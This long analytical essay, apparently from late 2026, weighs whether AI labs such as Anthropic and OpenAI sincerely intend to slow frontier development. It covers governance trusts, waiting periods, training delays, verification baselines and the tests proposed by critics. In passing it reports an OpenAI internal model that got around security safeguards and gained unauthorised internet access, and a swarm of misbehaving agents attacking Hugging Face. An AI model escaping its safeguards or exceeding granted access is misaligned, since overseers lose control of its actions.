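Later disclosures support some of this and weaken the rest. Samin was right that the trust could be overruled, but the founders and employees hold that power, not the outside investors he worried about. Amazon and Google own mostly non-voting stock. Anthropic also depends less on its next round of funding than it did. Mowshowitz calculates that it has $131 billion on hand, although it has promised to spend about $800 billion on computing power. The claim about dismissing the chief executive was a guess about an agreement that Samin hadn't seen, and publishing the agreement would settle it. Hastings's silence about catastrophic risk is weak evidence, because directors seldom discuss their views in public.

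No public record shows the trust ever blocking a release, removing a director or otherwise forcing Anthropic to give up money, and the same is true of the safety committee at OpenAI. This is some evidence that both bodies are powerless, but it doesn't prove it, as critics claim it does. Suppose a serious conflict between safety and profit arises one year in five, and a trust with real power would visibly intervene in half of those conflicts. The chance of seeing no intervention in three years is then 0.9³, or about 73%, compared with 100% for a powerless trust. An observer who initially put the probability that the trust has real power at 50% should lower it only to about 42%.

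Trustees may also win arguments privately, and leaders may never propose what they expect the trustees to veto. Outsiders can't distinguish this influence from weakness unless the trust reports on its work. It could publish how often it was consulted, how often it objected and what happened next, without describing any unreleased model. The agreement that sets out its powers contains no trade secrets about AI, so it is hard to see why Anthropic has kept it private for three years. If the company publishes the full agreement and it lets the trustees remove a chief executive who ignores them, that would be considerably better evidence of good faith than the trust's existence alone.

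## The labs' 2026 call to slow down

A trust or a state law limits one company and leaves its competitors free to go faster. In 2026 the heads of several leading labs called for pacing across the whole industry, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, replied that if they didn't start voluntarily, everyone would know the call was insincere. Critics seldom name such a test in advance, so the labs' conduct over the next three months is unusually useful evidence.

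### From a protest demand to a shared position

The protest group Stop the AI Race had asked the heads of the leading labs for a conditional pause, a promise to stop developing more capable models if every other major lab credibly does the same. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if everyone else joined in. This promise is weak evidence of good faith, because a lab never has to stop unless all its rivals do. A refusal is more informative, because a lab that blames competition for its speed loses that excuse once its competitors have agreed to stop.

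Anthropic came close to making the promise in early June, in a paper that Jack Clark co-wrote. It argued that the world should keep the option to slow down in case AI that improves itself outpaces society's ability to manage the risks. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did too. The Next Web notes that the paper stopped short of a unilateral pause and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

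Amodei's later position is hard to reconcile with this. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. A company that is only waiting for its rivals might call a pause infeasible, but one that also thinks a pause undesirable might not stop even if its rivals agreed to. Anyone citing the June paper as a promise should ask Anthropic whether it still applies.

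In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down, and signing it can't have taken much courage when so many senior colleagues had signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment, saying he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

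Amodei proposed a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

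1. Each leading lab admits embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. If Anthropic wants a slowdown for this reason, we should expect it to move people into safety research when it slows down.

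Other leaders endorsed the essay the same day. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them had to give anything up to say so, and Berkowitz pointed out that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

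### Sacks's challenge

Late that night, seven weeks before the midterm elections, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any law required them to. "If you don't, we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", he wrote, or an "election-season psyop".

The challenge is well reasoned. If every leading lab slows down together, none of them loses ground to the others, and all of them save money. Longer gaps between models would also give labs more time to recover each model's development cost. Smaller companies would find it harder to catch up if the rules also limited them. This is why some critics suggested that a pause would suit the leading firms. Amodei himself wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An insincere lab could therefore support a joint slowdown almost as readily as a sincere one. Slowing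 down alone is better evidence of good faith, because an insincere lab would have much less reason to do it.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and media at George Washington University, objected to letting the companies police themselves. His objection also applies to Sacks's test, because a lab that slows down voluntarily still decides how much to slow down, when to speed up again and what to tell the public. Someone could believe the labs are entirely sincere and still want a regulator to make these decisions.

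President Trump rejected the plan, and Parekh writes that Washington called it a hoax. The rejection left the labs without the government support that Amodei had said the second step might need, but it didn't prevent any of them from slowing down alone.

The labs gave three reasons for not simply doing so:

- **Competition.** A lab that slows down loses customers, staff and influence to the others. This is true, but it's also what makes a unilateral slowdown a costly signal.
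- **China.** Amodei argued that if American labs slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He put that lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A six-week delay would use up less than a quarter of even a six-month lead, so this argument rules out a long pause much more clearly than a short one.
- **Antitrust law.** American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, which is probably part of what Amodei meant when he called some forms of coordination "legally challenging". But the law restricts agreements. It does not stop a company from deciding by itself to train its next model later.

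### What happened to the three steps

The first step made the most progress. METR began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms, and the White House accord on superintelligence supported similar arrangements across the industry.

The second step had produced no common speed limit by early December. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that the company would find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree. On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published different ideas. Amodei proposed waiting periods and the power to block dangerous training. Altman and Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

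On the third step, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline may help in an emergency, but it doesn't slow AI development.

Meanwhile the labs kept releasing stronger models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, up from 169, and found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take more than four months. Epoch AI found that Fable 5.2 had beaten this trend. METR reported the same month that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months.

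These figures show that progress was still very fast ten weeks after the labs called for a slowdown. They don't show that the labs ignored their own call, because much of the work behind a model released in November probably took place before September. Amodei had also written that pacing didn't mean halting technical progress. But both labs released their models when they could have held them back.

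Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Almost any company would stop to fix a security failure like that, especially two months after the Hugging Face scandal, so the delay is only weak evidence of good faith, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

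Hassabis's endorsement is harder to connect with any change in conduct. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that on 29 November Google DeepMind credited the leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement, which Amodei had said labs should pursue very carefully, if at all. Google DeepMind may have been careful, but it was advertising what self-improvement had achieved rather than any limit on it.

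### Anthropic's voluntary actions

Amodei's second essay listed what Anthropic had done without being forced. News reports tended to merge several of these actions into one pause. They affect different stages of a model's life:

| Action | Details | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Later training | Pretraining of the next generation moves from November to January, or later if safety and security work lags | The schedule from before the decision |
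| Waiting period | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable | Records of who used the model and for what |
| Paused releases | No general release of new frontier models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve | The required standard and the test results |
| Limited internal use | Anthropic restricted staff use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | The dates and the number of users |
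| Staff transfers | Dozens of technical staff moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following | Team sizes before and after |
| Security | Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models, and more than 18,000 security issues fixed | An audit, since a count says nothing about severity |
| Embedded evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture | Their reports |

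Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Parekh notes that Amodei called the voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The staff transfers are probably the best evidence on the list. They are what we would expect if Amodei's explanation were true, and a company that only wanted headlines could have stopped at the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the first group moved indefinitely, mainly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and the running of models. The second group includes several senior leaders from the teams that build models. Losing such people from its most profitable work would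 hurt an insincere lab. However, Anthropic hasn't said how many people remain on those teams or how fast it is hiring replacements. If it moves 150 people but hires 300 more to work on capabilities, the transfers won't have slowed it down.

Anthropic's release pause came after Fable 5.2 had reached the top of Epoch AI's index. A company gives up less by withholding its next model when its current one is among the best available. This objection applies less to the delay to internal use, because staff go without a tool they could have used to beat competitors. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei calling both the pause and the internal delay "costly delays".

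Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the news, adding about $100 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1.5 trillion. Some of the rise may have had other causes, such as weekend rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking. Investors may also have thought that caution would reduce the risk of an accident or a harsh new law. Still, the rise weakens the claim that Anthropic made a sacrifice. Its leaders could not have counted on the rise, but they had reasons to want good news. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, and shortly before the company's market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

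Anthropic's rules probably did not require the delay. Constantin notes that Anthropic had said weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But in February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and since then its scaling policy has not clearly required a delay while a competitor is as close as OpenAI was in November. A purely commercial lab could have cited GPT-6.2 Astra as a reason to start training on time.

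### How much the waiting period slows research

The 14-day wait is an attempt to slow recursive self-improvement directly. In the same essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require labs to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen that period substantially. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he proposed.

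A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days because researchers can continue with the previous model. Suppose the old model lets a lab do research at 1.5 times the speed of unaided humans, and the new one at twice that speed. In 14 days with the old model, the lab does 21 days' worth of unaided research. With the new model it would have done 28. Once the wait ends, the lab needs three and a half days at the faster speed to make up the missing seven. If the wait lasts *T* days, the delay is

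*T* × (1 − old speed ÷ new speed).

With *T* = 14, that is 14 × (1 − 0.75) = 3.5 days. With *T* between 60 and 90, it is 15 to 22.5 days per new model. The effect grows if each model is much better at research than the last, which is also when a speed limit would matter most.

Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, predicts in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that adopting Anthropic's 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic is continuing its research in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect. All these figures are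 very uncertain.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since a late release can lose customers even if it barely changes when AI becomes dangerous. By the same rough method used to estimate the cost of withholding Mythos, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic about as much, $400 million to $800 million, because its revenue had grown in the meantime. The delay would cost much less if better methods let the company make up the lost time before release.

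In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks the offer is hopelessly small. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then buy 84 days, even if no progress took place during them. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's strategy but a weaker one to its sincerity, because a person can sincerely take a first step that is far too short. But Amodei said in September that the world needed an extra year or two. If Anthropic is still waiting 14 days a year from now, it will be hard to believe that it sees this as a first step towards a delay of that length.

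### Why nobody can check that a lab is pacing

A lab slows down when it goes slower than it otherwise would have, but outsiders can observe only how fast it actually went. Suppose two labs each improved their models by 10 points last year on some agreed scale. This year, AI assistance would let the first improve by 20 points, but it holds back and improves by 16. The second could manage only 16 and makes no effort to slow down. Both labs sped up by 60% and both can tell the public that they are pacing their progress, but outsiders can't tell from the results which one held back.

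Anthropic's training delay has the same problem, because the company announced the original November date and the new January date together. This uncertainty makes the announcement considerably weaker evidence. Suppose a sincere lab would announce a real delay with probability 0.45, while an insincere lab would announce a real delay with probability 0.1 and describe its ordinary schedule as a delay with probability 0.2. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.45 ÷ 0.3, or 1.5, which raises an observer's confidence that the lab is sincere from 50% to 60%. If METR confirmed that Anthropic had been ready to start in November, the ratio would rise to 4.5 and the observer's confidence to about 82%. METR's team inside Anthropic may be able to check this in old planning documents.

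OpenAI has published the closest thing to a common measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Cornelißen (2026), in the German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, observes that since Amodei's first essay nobody had answered the obvious question of how to measure the pace of AI. OpenAI disclosed the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, where a lower value means better prediction. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5's value of about 0.99 means that it gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37% on a typical step (e^−0.99 ≈ 0.37).

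*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), found that this value fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The typical chance of a correct prediction rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The change came around February, so the figures support Amodei's claim that progress had sped up. They don't show whether OpenAI has slowed down since September.

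Publishing the figures is moderately good evidence of OpenAI's good faith, because Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and few customers will have noticed them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for making a real sacrifice and quotes Kokotajlo's point that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. However, OpenAI calculated the measure on its own private computer code, so other labs can't produce comparable figures unless they all test on the same text.

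### A baseline that would work

A lab that wants credit for slowing down should publish how fast it was going before. Three measures would cover most of what matters if the lab reports all of them, since each is easy to evade alone.

| Measure | What the lab would report | How a lab could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Computing power used each quarter for frontier models and for experiments | Find methods that get more from the same chips |
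| Time from finishing a model to using it | The dates when training ended, when researchers began using the model and when customers did | Call a finished model unfinished, or divide one large advance into several small ones |
| Release intervals | The date of each frontier release and its score on agreed tests | Release rarely while racing ahead internally |

The first weakness is serious because, according to a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it. A perplexity score on shared text would help reveal this kind of progress. The second weakness already affects Anthropic's 14-day rule, which applies to a model that "advances the frontier", because Anthropic will presumably decide which models do.

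To see how the measures would work together, suppose a lab reports that in the year to September 2026 it used 100 units of training compute, waited 3 days before letting its researchers use each new model, and released a frontier model every 60 days. It promises that in the next year it will use no more than 120 units, wait at least 14 days, and leave at least 90 days between releases. An auditor then finds that it used 180 units, waited 15 days, and left 95 days between releases. The lab kept the two promises that the public could most easily understand but broke the one that probably mattered most. If it had published only its release dates, it would have appeared to be slowing down as promised.

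Exact figures could help competitors or thieves. A lab could avoid this by setting its first quarter's figure at 100 and reporting later quarters in proportion, while an embedded evaluator checks the underlying numbers. It could also record its planned schedule in sealed form, for example by giving it to METR in advance, so that a later claim of delay could be checked against it. Neither measure would reveal how to build a model.

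### Has Sacks's test been passed?

Sacks did not say how much the labs had to slow down, by when, or whether one lab could pass if the others failed. Whether they passed depends on what one assumes about these points.

If any voluntary sacrifice is enough to pass Sacks's test, Anthropic has very probably passed. It moved staff away from building models and delayed training before any law required it. OpenAI's case is weaker, since its clearest delay followed a security failure, but it did publish its perplexity figures. If the test is whether the frontier as a whole has slowed down, the labs had failed it by early December, when new models were still beating the trend. If the test is whether each lab is moving more slowly than it would have without the promise, the result can't be determined, because no lab has published a baseline. That is the fairest verdict overall, because this version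 of the test is closest to what pacing means.

The evidence is clearer on Sacks's other suggestion, that the call was an election-season trick. If it was, the labs should have lost interest after the midterm elections in early November. Instead, Anthropic announced its most expensive steps almost four weeks later, and OpenAI published its perplexity figures in the same period. However, Democrats won the House of Representatives, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. A lab that wanted to influence the coming laws would also have stayed interested.

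Amodei's proposals count somewhat against the capture theory. He wants independent testers and a government able to block both releases and internal training, with rules that apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and not on start-ups. In 2025 he wrote that state laws should be narrowly focused on transparency. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he now wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. Samin complained that Anthropic's leaders always revise their views in the profitable direction, but this revision goes the other way. However, nobody had yet introduced a bill based on the essay, and labs had asked for heavy rules before when no legislature was about to impose them. Better evidence will come in 2027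 if a committee takes up a bill with a 60-day wait and Anthropic has to decide whether to lobby for that wait.

Sacks also overstated what a lab's failure to act would prove. Inaction would have been evidence of insincerity, but a lab might also have done nothing because it believed that slowing down alone would only let someone less careful take the lead. By his own reasoning, Sacks should think at least slightly better of Anthropic than he did in September, even if he still opposes everything it wants from Congress.

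### What is fair to ask of one lab

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a lab should stop alone. Häggström believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against and Mowshowitz has defended. The answer depends on how other labs and governments would respond. If the other labs would carry on at the same speed, the lab that stops gives up its influence and gains the world little time, but if its decision would shock governments into acting, it might accomplish more than years of careful competition. Nobody knows which is more likely, and a sincere lab could hold either view, so it is unfair to treat a refusal to stop alone as proof of bad faith.

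It is fair to ask a single lab to take steps that are worth taking whatever its rivals do. A lab can publish a baseline, let an evaluator verify its delays, and announce schedule changes before the original date passes. When it has a lead, it can also slow down enough to give up part of it. Anthropic had more room to do this in June, when it thought it was well ahead, than in November, when OpenAI was level with it. The public doesn't know how much Anthropic used Mythos to build its next model while withholding Mythos from most customers.

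A lab that says it would go slower if others did can also make that claim precise. Anthropic could promise to extend its wait from 14 days to 60 as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same, with METR or another evaluator checking all three. Company lawyers might worry that such an offer looks like an invitation to collude, in which case the lab could use an existing US Justice Department procedure to describe the plan and ask whether the department would challenge it under antitrust law. Asking would take little effort. If the department objected, the labs' legal excuse would be much more convincing, and if it did not object, they would have one fewer reason to hold off.

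## What each camp says would change its mind

Sacks's challenge to slow down was useful because he issued it before the labs had acted. Members of other camps have also said what would change their minds, or at least what they want labs to do. When they haven't, outsiders can only infer a test from their arguments, and they haven't promised to abide by it.

### Advocates of a pause

Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to work on smarter-than-human AI. In 2023 he reviewed the safety policies that leading companies had written for the British government's AI summit. He gave them all an F, though some got "a much higher F grade than others". He mainly objected that the companies planned to keep building stronger models unless a stated danger appeared. He would have found the situation much less dire if they had promised not to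 build stronger models unless they really needed to, and had said what would show the need. A lab could easily keep such a promise by counting a rival's new model as a need, so the promise would be evidence of good faith only if the listed needs seldom arose.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum proposes a more drastic test. Its author thinks that a leading lab that fears causing human extinction should close and say why, because governments could hardly ignore a company that gave up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The author also thinks that a lab that won't close now should say when it would, and how anyone could tell that it had reached that point. One reader replied that people would think the company had closed because it couldn't win the race. Another thought that only OpenAI or Anthropic could do this convincingly, since most people would see any other lab that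 closed as a failing business making excuses.

The closure of a solvent lab would be very strong evidence that it was sincere, but a lab staying open is almost no evidence that it is insincere. The same is true of other rare sacrifices. If 2% of sincere labs and 0.1% of insincere ones would close in a given year, an observer who was 50% confident that a lab was sincere should become about 95% confident if it closed, and drop only to about 49.5% if it stayed open that year.

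Soares doesn't rely on this test. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky write that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, the company might well replace him, and other developers would carry on. They add that the executives of the top companies don't seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with, though they would like to be wrong. This suggests a test they might accept, which is whether a lab keeps a burdensome agreement with outsiders when it could easily get out of it.

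The most precise tests from this camp come from a LessWrong writer who wants the public to be much harsher towards the labs. The writer ranked several actions by how hard they would be to explain without good faith, and estimated the chance that at least one leading lab would take each within a year. Consistent public support for an American bill to pause AI development, conditional on an international agreement, ranked first, with a 1% chance. The writer gave a 10% chance to giving up any right to approve what outside evaluators publish, 20% to publishing an account of an incident before anyone else discovers it, and 60% to supporting a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act". The writer promised to argue for a less hostile attitude if labs did these things.

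People can disagree even about these tests, for example about whether Anthropic's power to require redactions in METR's reports amounts to a right to approve them.

### Safety researchers who work with labs

In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman published a numbered list of requests, *Asks for Anthropic*. He considered Anthropic the best of the leading labs on safety and the most likely to listen, and said that a list for any other lab would be longer. Among other things, he wanted Anthropic to:

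- give outside testers good access before release and let them publish their findings
- stop opposing good regulation, and perhaps be more open about its lobbying
- publish the agreement that sets out the powers of its Long-Term Benefit Trust
- release everyone from non-disparagement agreements
- set up a programme that rewards people for finding flaws in its models, as it had promised a year earlier

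Two and a half days later he added that the list was fine but publishing it had been a poor use of everyone's attention. Hatfield-Dodds, of Anthropic, replied that many of the requests were impossible to carry out. He wrote that AI safety had no recognised auditors or audit standards yet, so the company would have to decide which of many volunteers to admit, how to secure their access, and who could say what about the results.

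The list has a date, so we can check what Anthropic did afterwards. Anthropic soon set up the rewards programme, and Stein-Perlman marked that request as done. It has partly met the request about non-disparagement agreements. In 2026 it gave METR deeper access than Stein-Perlman had asked for, which suggests that Hatfield-Dodds's explanation was more than an excuse, although by then the White House was also pressing labs to accept auditors. But Anthropic has still not published the trust's agreement, and a shortage of auditors doesn't explain why.

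In 2023, before he joined Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on Cold Takes. He asked companies to invest in security beyond what business requires, avoid hype, discuss in advance when they would stop training stronger models, and warn investors and staff that they might one day give up profit for safety. He disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at Anthropic and owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

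When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky often asks himself, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" This is close to asking how likely an insincere lab would be to make the same decision. A safety measure taken for publicity is evidence about the public rather than the lab, but Karnofsky adds in a footnote that it is still encouraging, because it shows that enough people care about the risk to make the publicity worth having.

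By October 2025 Karnofsky was at Anthropic and had a different method. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that anyone who trusts a company because of one big promise or one governance mechanism will be disappointed. He would show a recruit about 20 things Anthropic had done more responsibly than its competitors and ask for a judgement of them as a whole. He said people who can't make such a judgement needn't trust any AI company. The advice is sensible, but he didn't say how many of the 20 would have to fail before he changed his mind, or which bad decisions also belonged on the list.

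### Critics of corporate power

This camp has named no voluntary safety measure that would earn its trust, because it wants regulation that doesn't depend on trusting the labs. AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* starts from the premise that "blind trust in their benevolence is not an option" and recommends that governments enforce existing laws and write simple, firm rules. When AI Now and Accountable Tech announced the framework, AI Now's Sarah Myers West said voluntary commitments were no substitute for enforceable regulation. A person can hold this view without taking a position on the labs' motives.

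Some members of the camp do make claims about motive. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, said in 2023 that the industry leaders warning about AI were not acting in good faith. NewsBusters' *Signal President Says Big Tech Concern About AI Not In 'Good Faith'* (2023) quotes her Guardian interview, in which she said they could unplug their data centres or blow the whistle. Taken literally, these are tests of good faith, and employees have since met the whistleblowing test more clearly than any chief executive has.

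AI Now also complains that companies call for regulation in public and lobby against it in private. We can infer that a lab would answer this complaint if its private lobbying matched its public statements, but that supporting a weak law probably wouldn't answer it. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a transparency law like the one Amodei proposed could undermine stronger state rules, and that AI firms should not write their own rules.

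### Opponents of regulation

Sacks set the best-known test from this camp. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky set a similar one in July 2026, when lab employees signed a request for Washington's help in preparing to slow AI development. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, according to an early report, The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Most of the signatories had no power to stop their companies' work, but the objection is reasonable when applied to the chief executives who signed.

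Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told reporters in June 2025 that safe and responsible development happens in the open, and added, "Don’t do it in a dark room and tell me it’s safe" (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sells chips to the people who would build on openly released models, so this test favors his business. None of the three men has said how much openness or delay would be enough.

### Lab staff

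For people inside a lab, the most serious test is what would make them leave. Hatfield-Dodds keeps a written list of things that would, most of it private. A philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 wrote publicly that losing the freedom to write about AI would be a strong reason to quit. Outsiders can partly check this by watching whether the philosopher keeps publishing essays and whether any of them embarrass the company.

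Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he personally would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm if it chose to and that showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were ambiguous, he would favour a pause that might bring regulation or persuade other companies to stop, but not if everyone would laugh and keep racing. He has set a real condition for stopping, but most warnings will probably be ambiguous, and the decision would then depend on a guess about how governments and other companies would respond.

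Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026 shows how one employee applied such standards. He told Mills that he left because models were becoming harder to monitor while the pressure to win was growing. He expected that a racing company would eventually "skip steps in the oversight process". An embedded evaluator could look for skipped steps by comparing the required checks with the completed ones. Coxon also urged other researchers to ask whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions", Fortune (2026) reports.

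Alex Turner left Google DeepMind that June after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models, reportedly with even fewer restrictions than OpenAI had accepted. Hassabis and other senior staff had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page alternative with contract language and ways to enforce it, but the senior policy staff who were to assess it never replied. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says the signers have three honest options: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or leave.

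Turner also proposes a test for the common argument that careful people do more good from inside a lab. He argues that if they have real influence, it should have produced at least one binding restriction in a case this clear. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Drafts of the contract would show whether anyone at Google asked for restrictions and what happened to the request.

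### Which actions would persuade several camps

The table compares seven actions. Entries in italics are inferred from a camp's arguments. The others are based on something a member has said, though few of these members speak for their whole camp.

| Action by a lab | Pause advocates | Researchers who work with labs | Critics of corporate power | Opponents of regulation | Lab staff | Rival explanation |
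|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes while solvent | Yes, it shows the fear is real | *Yes, but useful research ends* | Yes, leaders could unplug the machines | Yes, they "could just stop" | *Yes, but perhaps a mistake* | It was losing the race |
| Slows down alone for months | *Yes, though it is too little* | *Yes, if an evaluator confirms it* | *A little, since the lab decides when to speed up* | Yes, Sacks asked for it | *Yes, if careless rivals don't gain* | It wasn't ready anyway |
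| Lets evaluators publish freely | Yes, outsiders can check its claims | Yes, they asked for it | *No, the lab can end the arrangement* | *A little, but it could lead to new rules* | *Yes, it supports what they say* | The government expects it |
| Backs a costly law before it passes | Yes, if the lab used to oppose it | Yes, they asked for better advocacy | *Yes, if the rules are firm* | No, it looks like capture | *Yes, it binds rivals too* | It hurts smaller rivals more |
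| Publishes its model weights | No, it spreads the danger | No, safeguards become harder to enforce | *Divided, since it spreads power but binds nobody* | Yes, safe work happens in the open | At Anthropic, no | It attracts developers |
| Refuses a military contract on principle | *A little, since it doesn't slow AI* | *Yes, it gave up money* | *Yes, if it refuses surveillance work* | No, officials called it posturing | Yes, Turner wanted Google to | Politics or branding |
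| Publishes all its lobbying | *Yes, they suspect obstruction* | Perhaps, as one suggested | *Yes, it answers their complaint* | *Yes, capture would be visible* | *Yes, if they trust their policy team* | The real lobbying moves to phone calls |

Closing a solvent company has the widest support but is very unlikely. Publishing all lobbying is much more practical. An honest lab would face little more than some awkwardness with legislators, while a lab that says one thing in public and another in private would reveal the inconsistency. An observer can also judge the result without first deciding how dangerous AI is. But lobbyists can talk instead of writing, so a lab would have to include summaries of meetings and the positions of trade groups it funds.

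### When the quarrel is about risk

The camps disagree most sharply about publishing model weights, and even if they agreed about a lab's motives, they could still disagree about whether it was right to publish. Huang thinks openness makes AI safer. Soares thinks releasing weights already does more harm than good and would at some point effectively guarantee extinction. Fortune (2025) reports that Amodei calls the argument about open source a "red herring" because anyone can download a model's weights without understanding how the model works.

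Good faith means acting on the concerns a lab itself has stated, so the same release can count differently for different labs. Meta defended open release in its 2023 answers to the British government, so if it publishes a model, it is acting as it said it would, whether or not its estimate of the danger is right. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos after warning that the model was too good at hacking for general release, that would be strong evidence that it didn't believe its warning. Critics who think Meta is reckless wouldn't be satisfied by evidence of its sincerity, so they should try to change its mind about the risk.

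People are similarly divided over whether a lab should keep training while a Chinese lab is close behind. Someone who thinks any superintelligence will kill everyone sees no benefit in building it first, while someone who mainly fears a dictatorship with powerful AI sees a large benefit. Before arguing about the lab's sincerity, the two could ask each other what they would do in its place if they were sincere. If their answers differ, they can learn little about the lab's motives from its decision to continue.

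### Gaming a named test

Once critics say which action would impress them, even an insincere lab has a reason to take it. The blogger lovkush heard this objection at a party after suggesting to an Anthropic researcher that lab staff should say publicly what would make them resign. The researcher expected a "checkbox exercise" in which people copied a standard statement that committed them to nothing. lovkush then proposed that staff declare every six months that they had reconsidered their jobs and decided to stay or leave. People could copy that too, but lovkush thought most would be reluctant to claim they had reflected when they hadn't.

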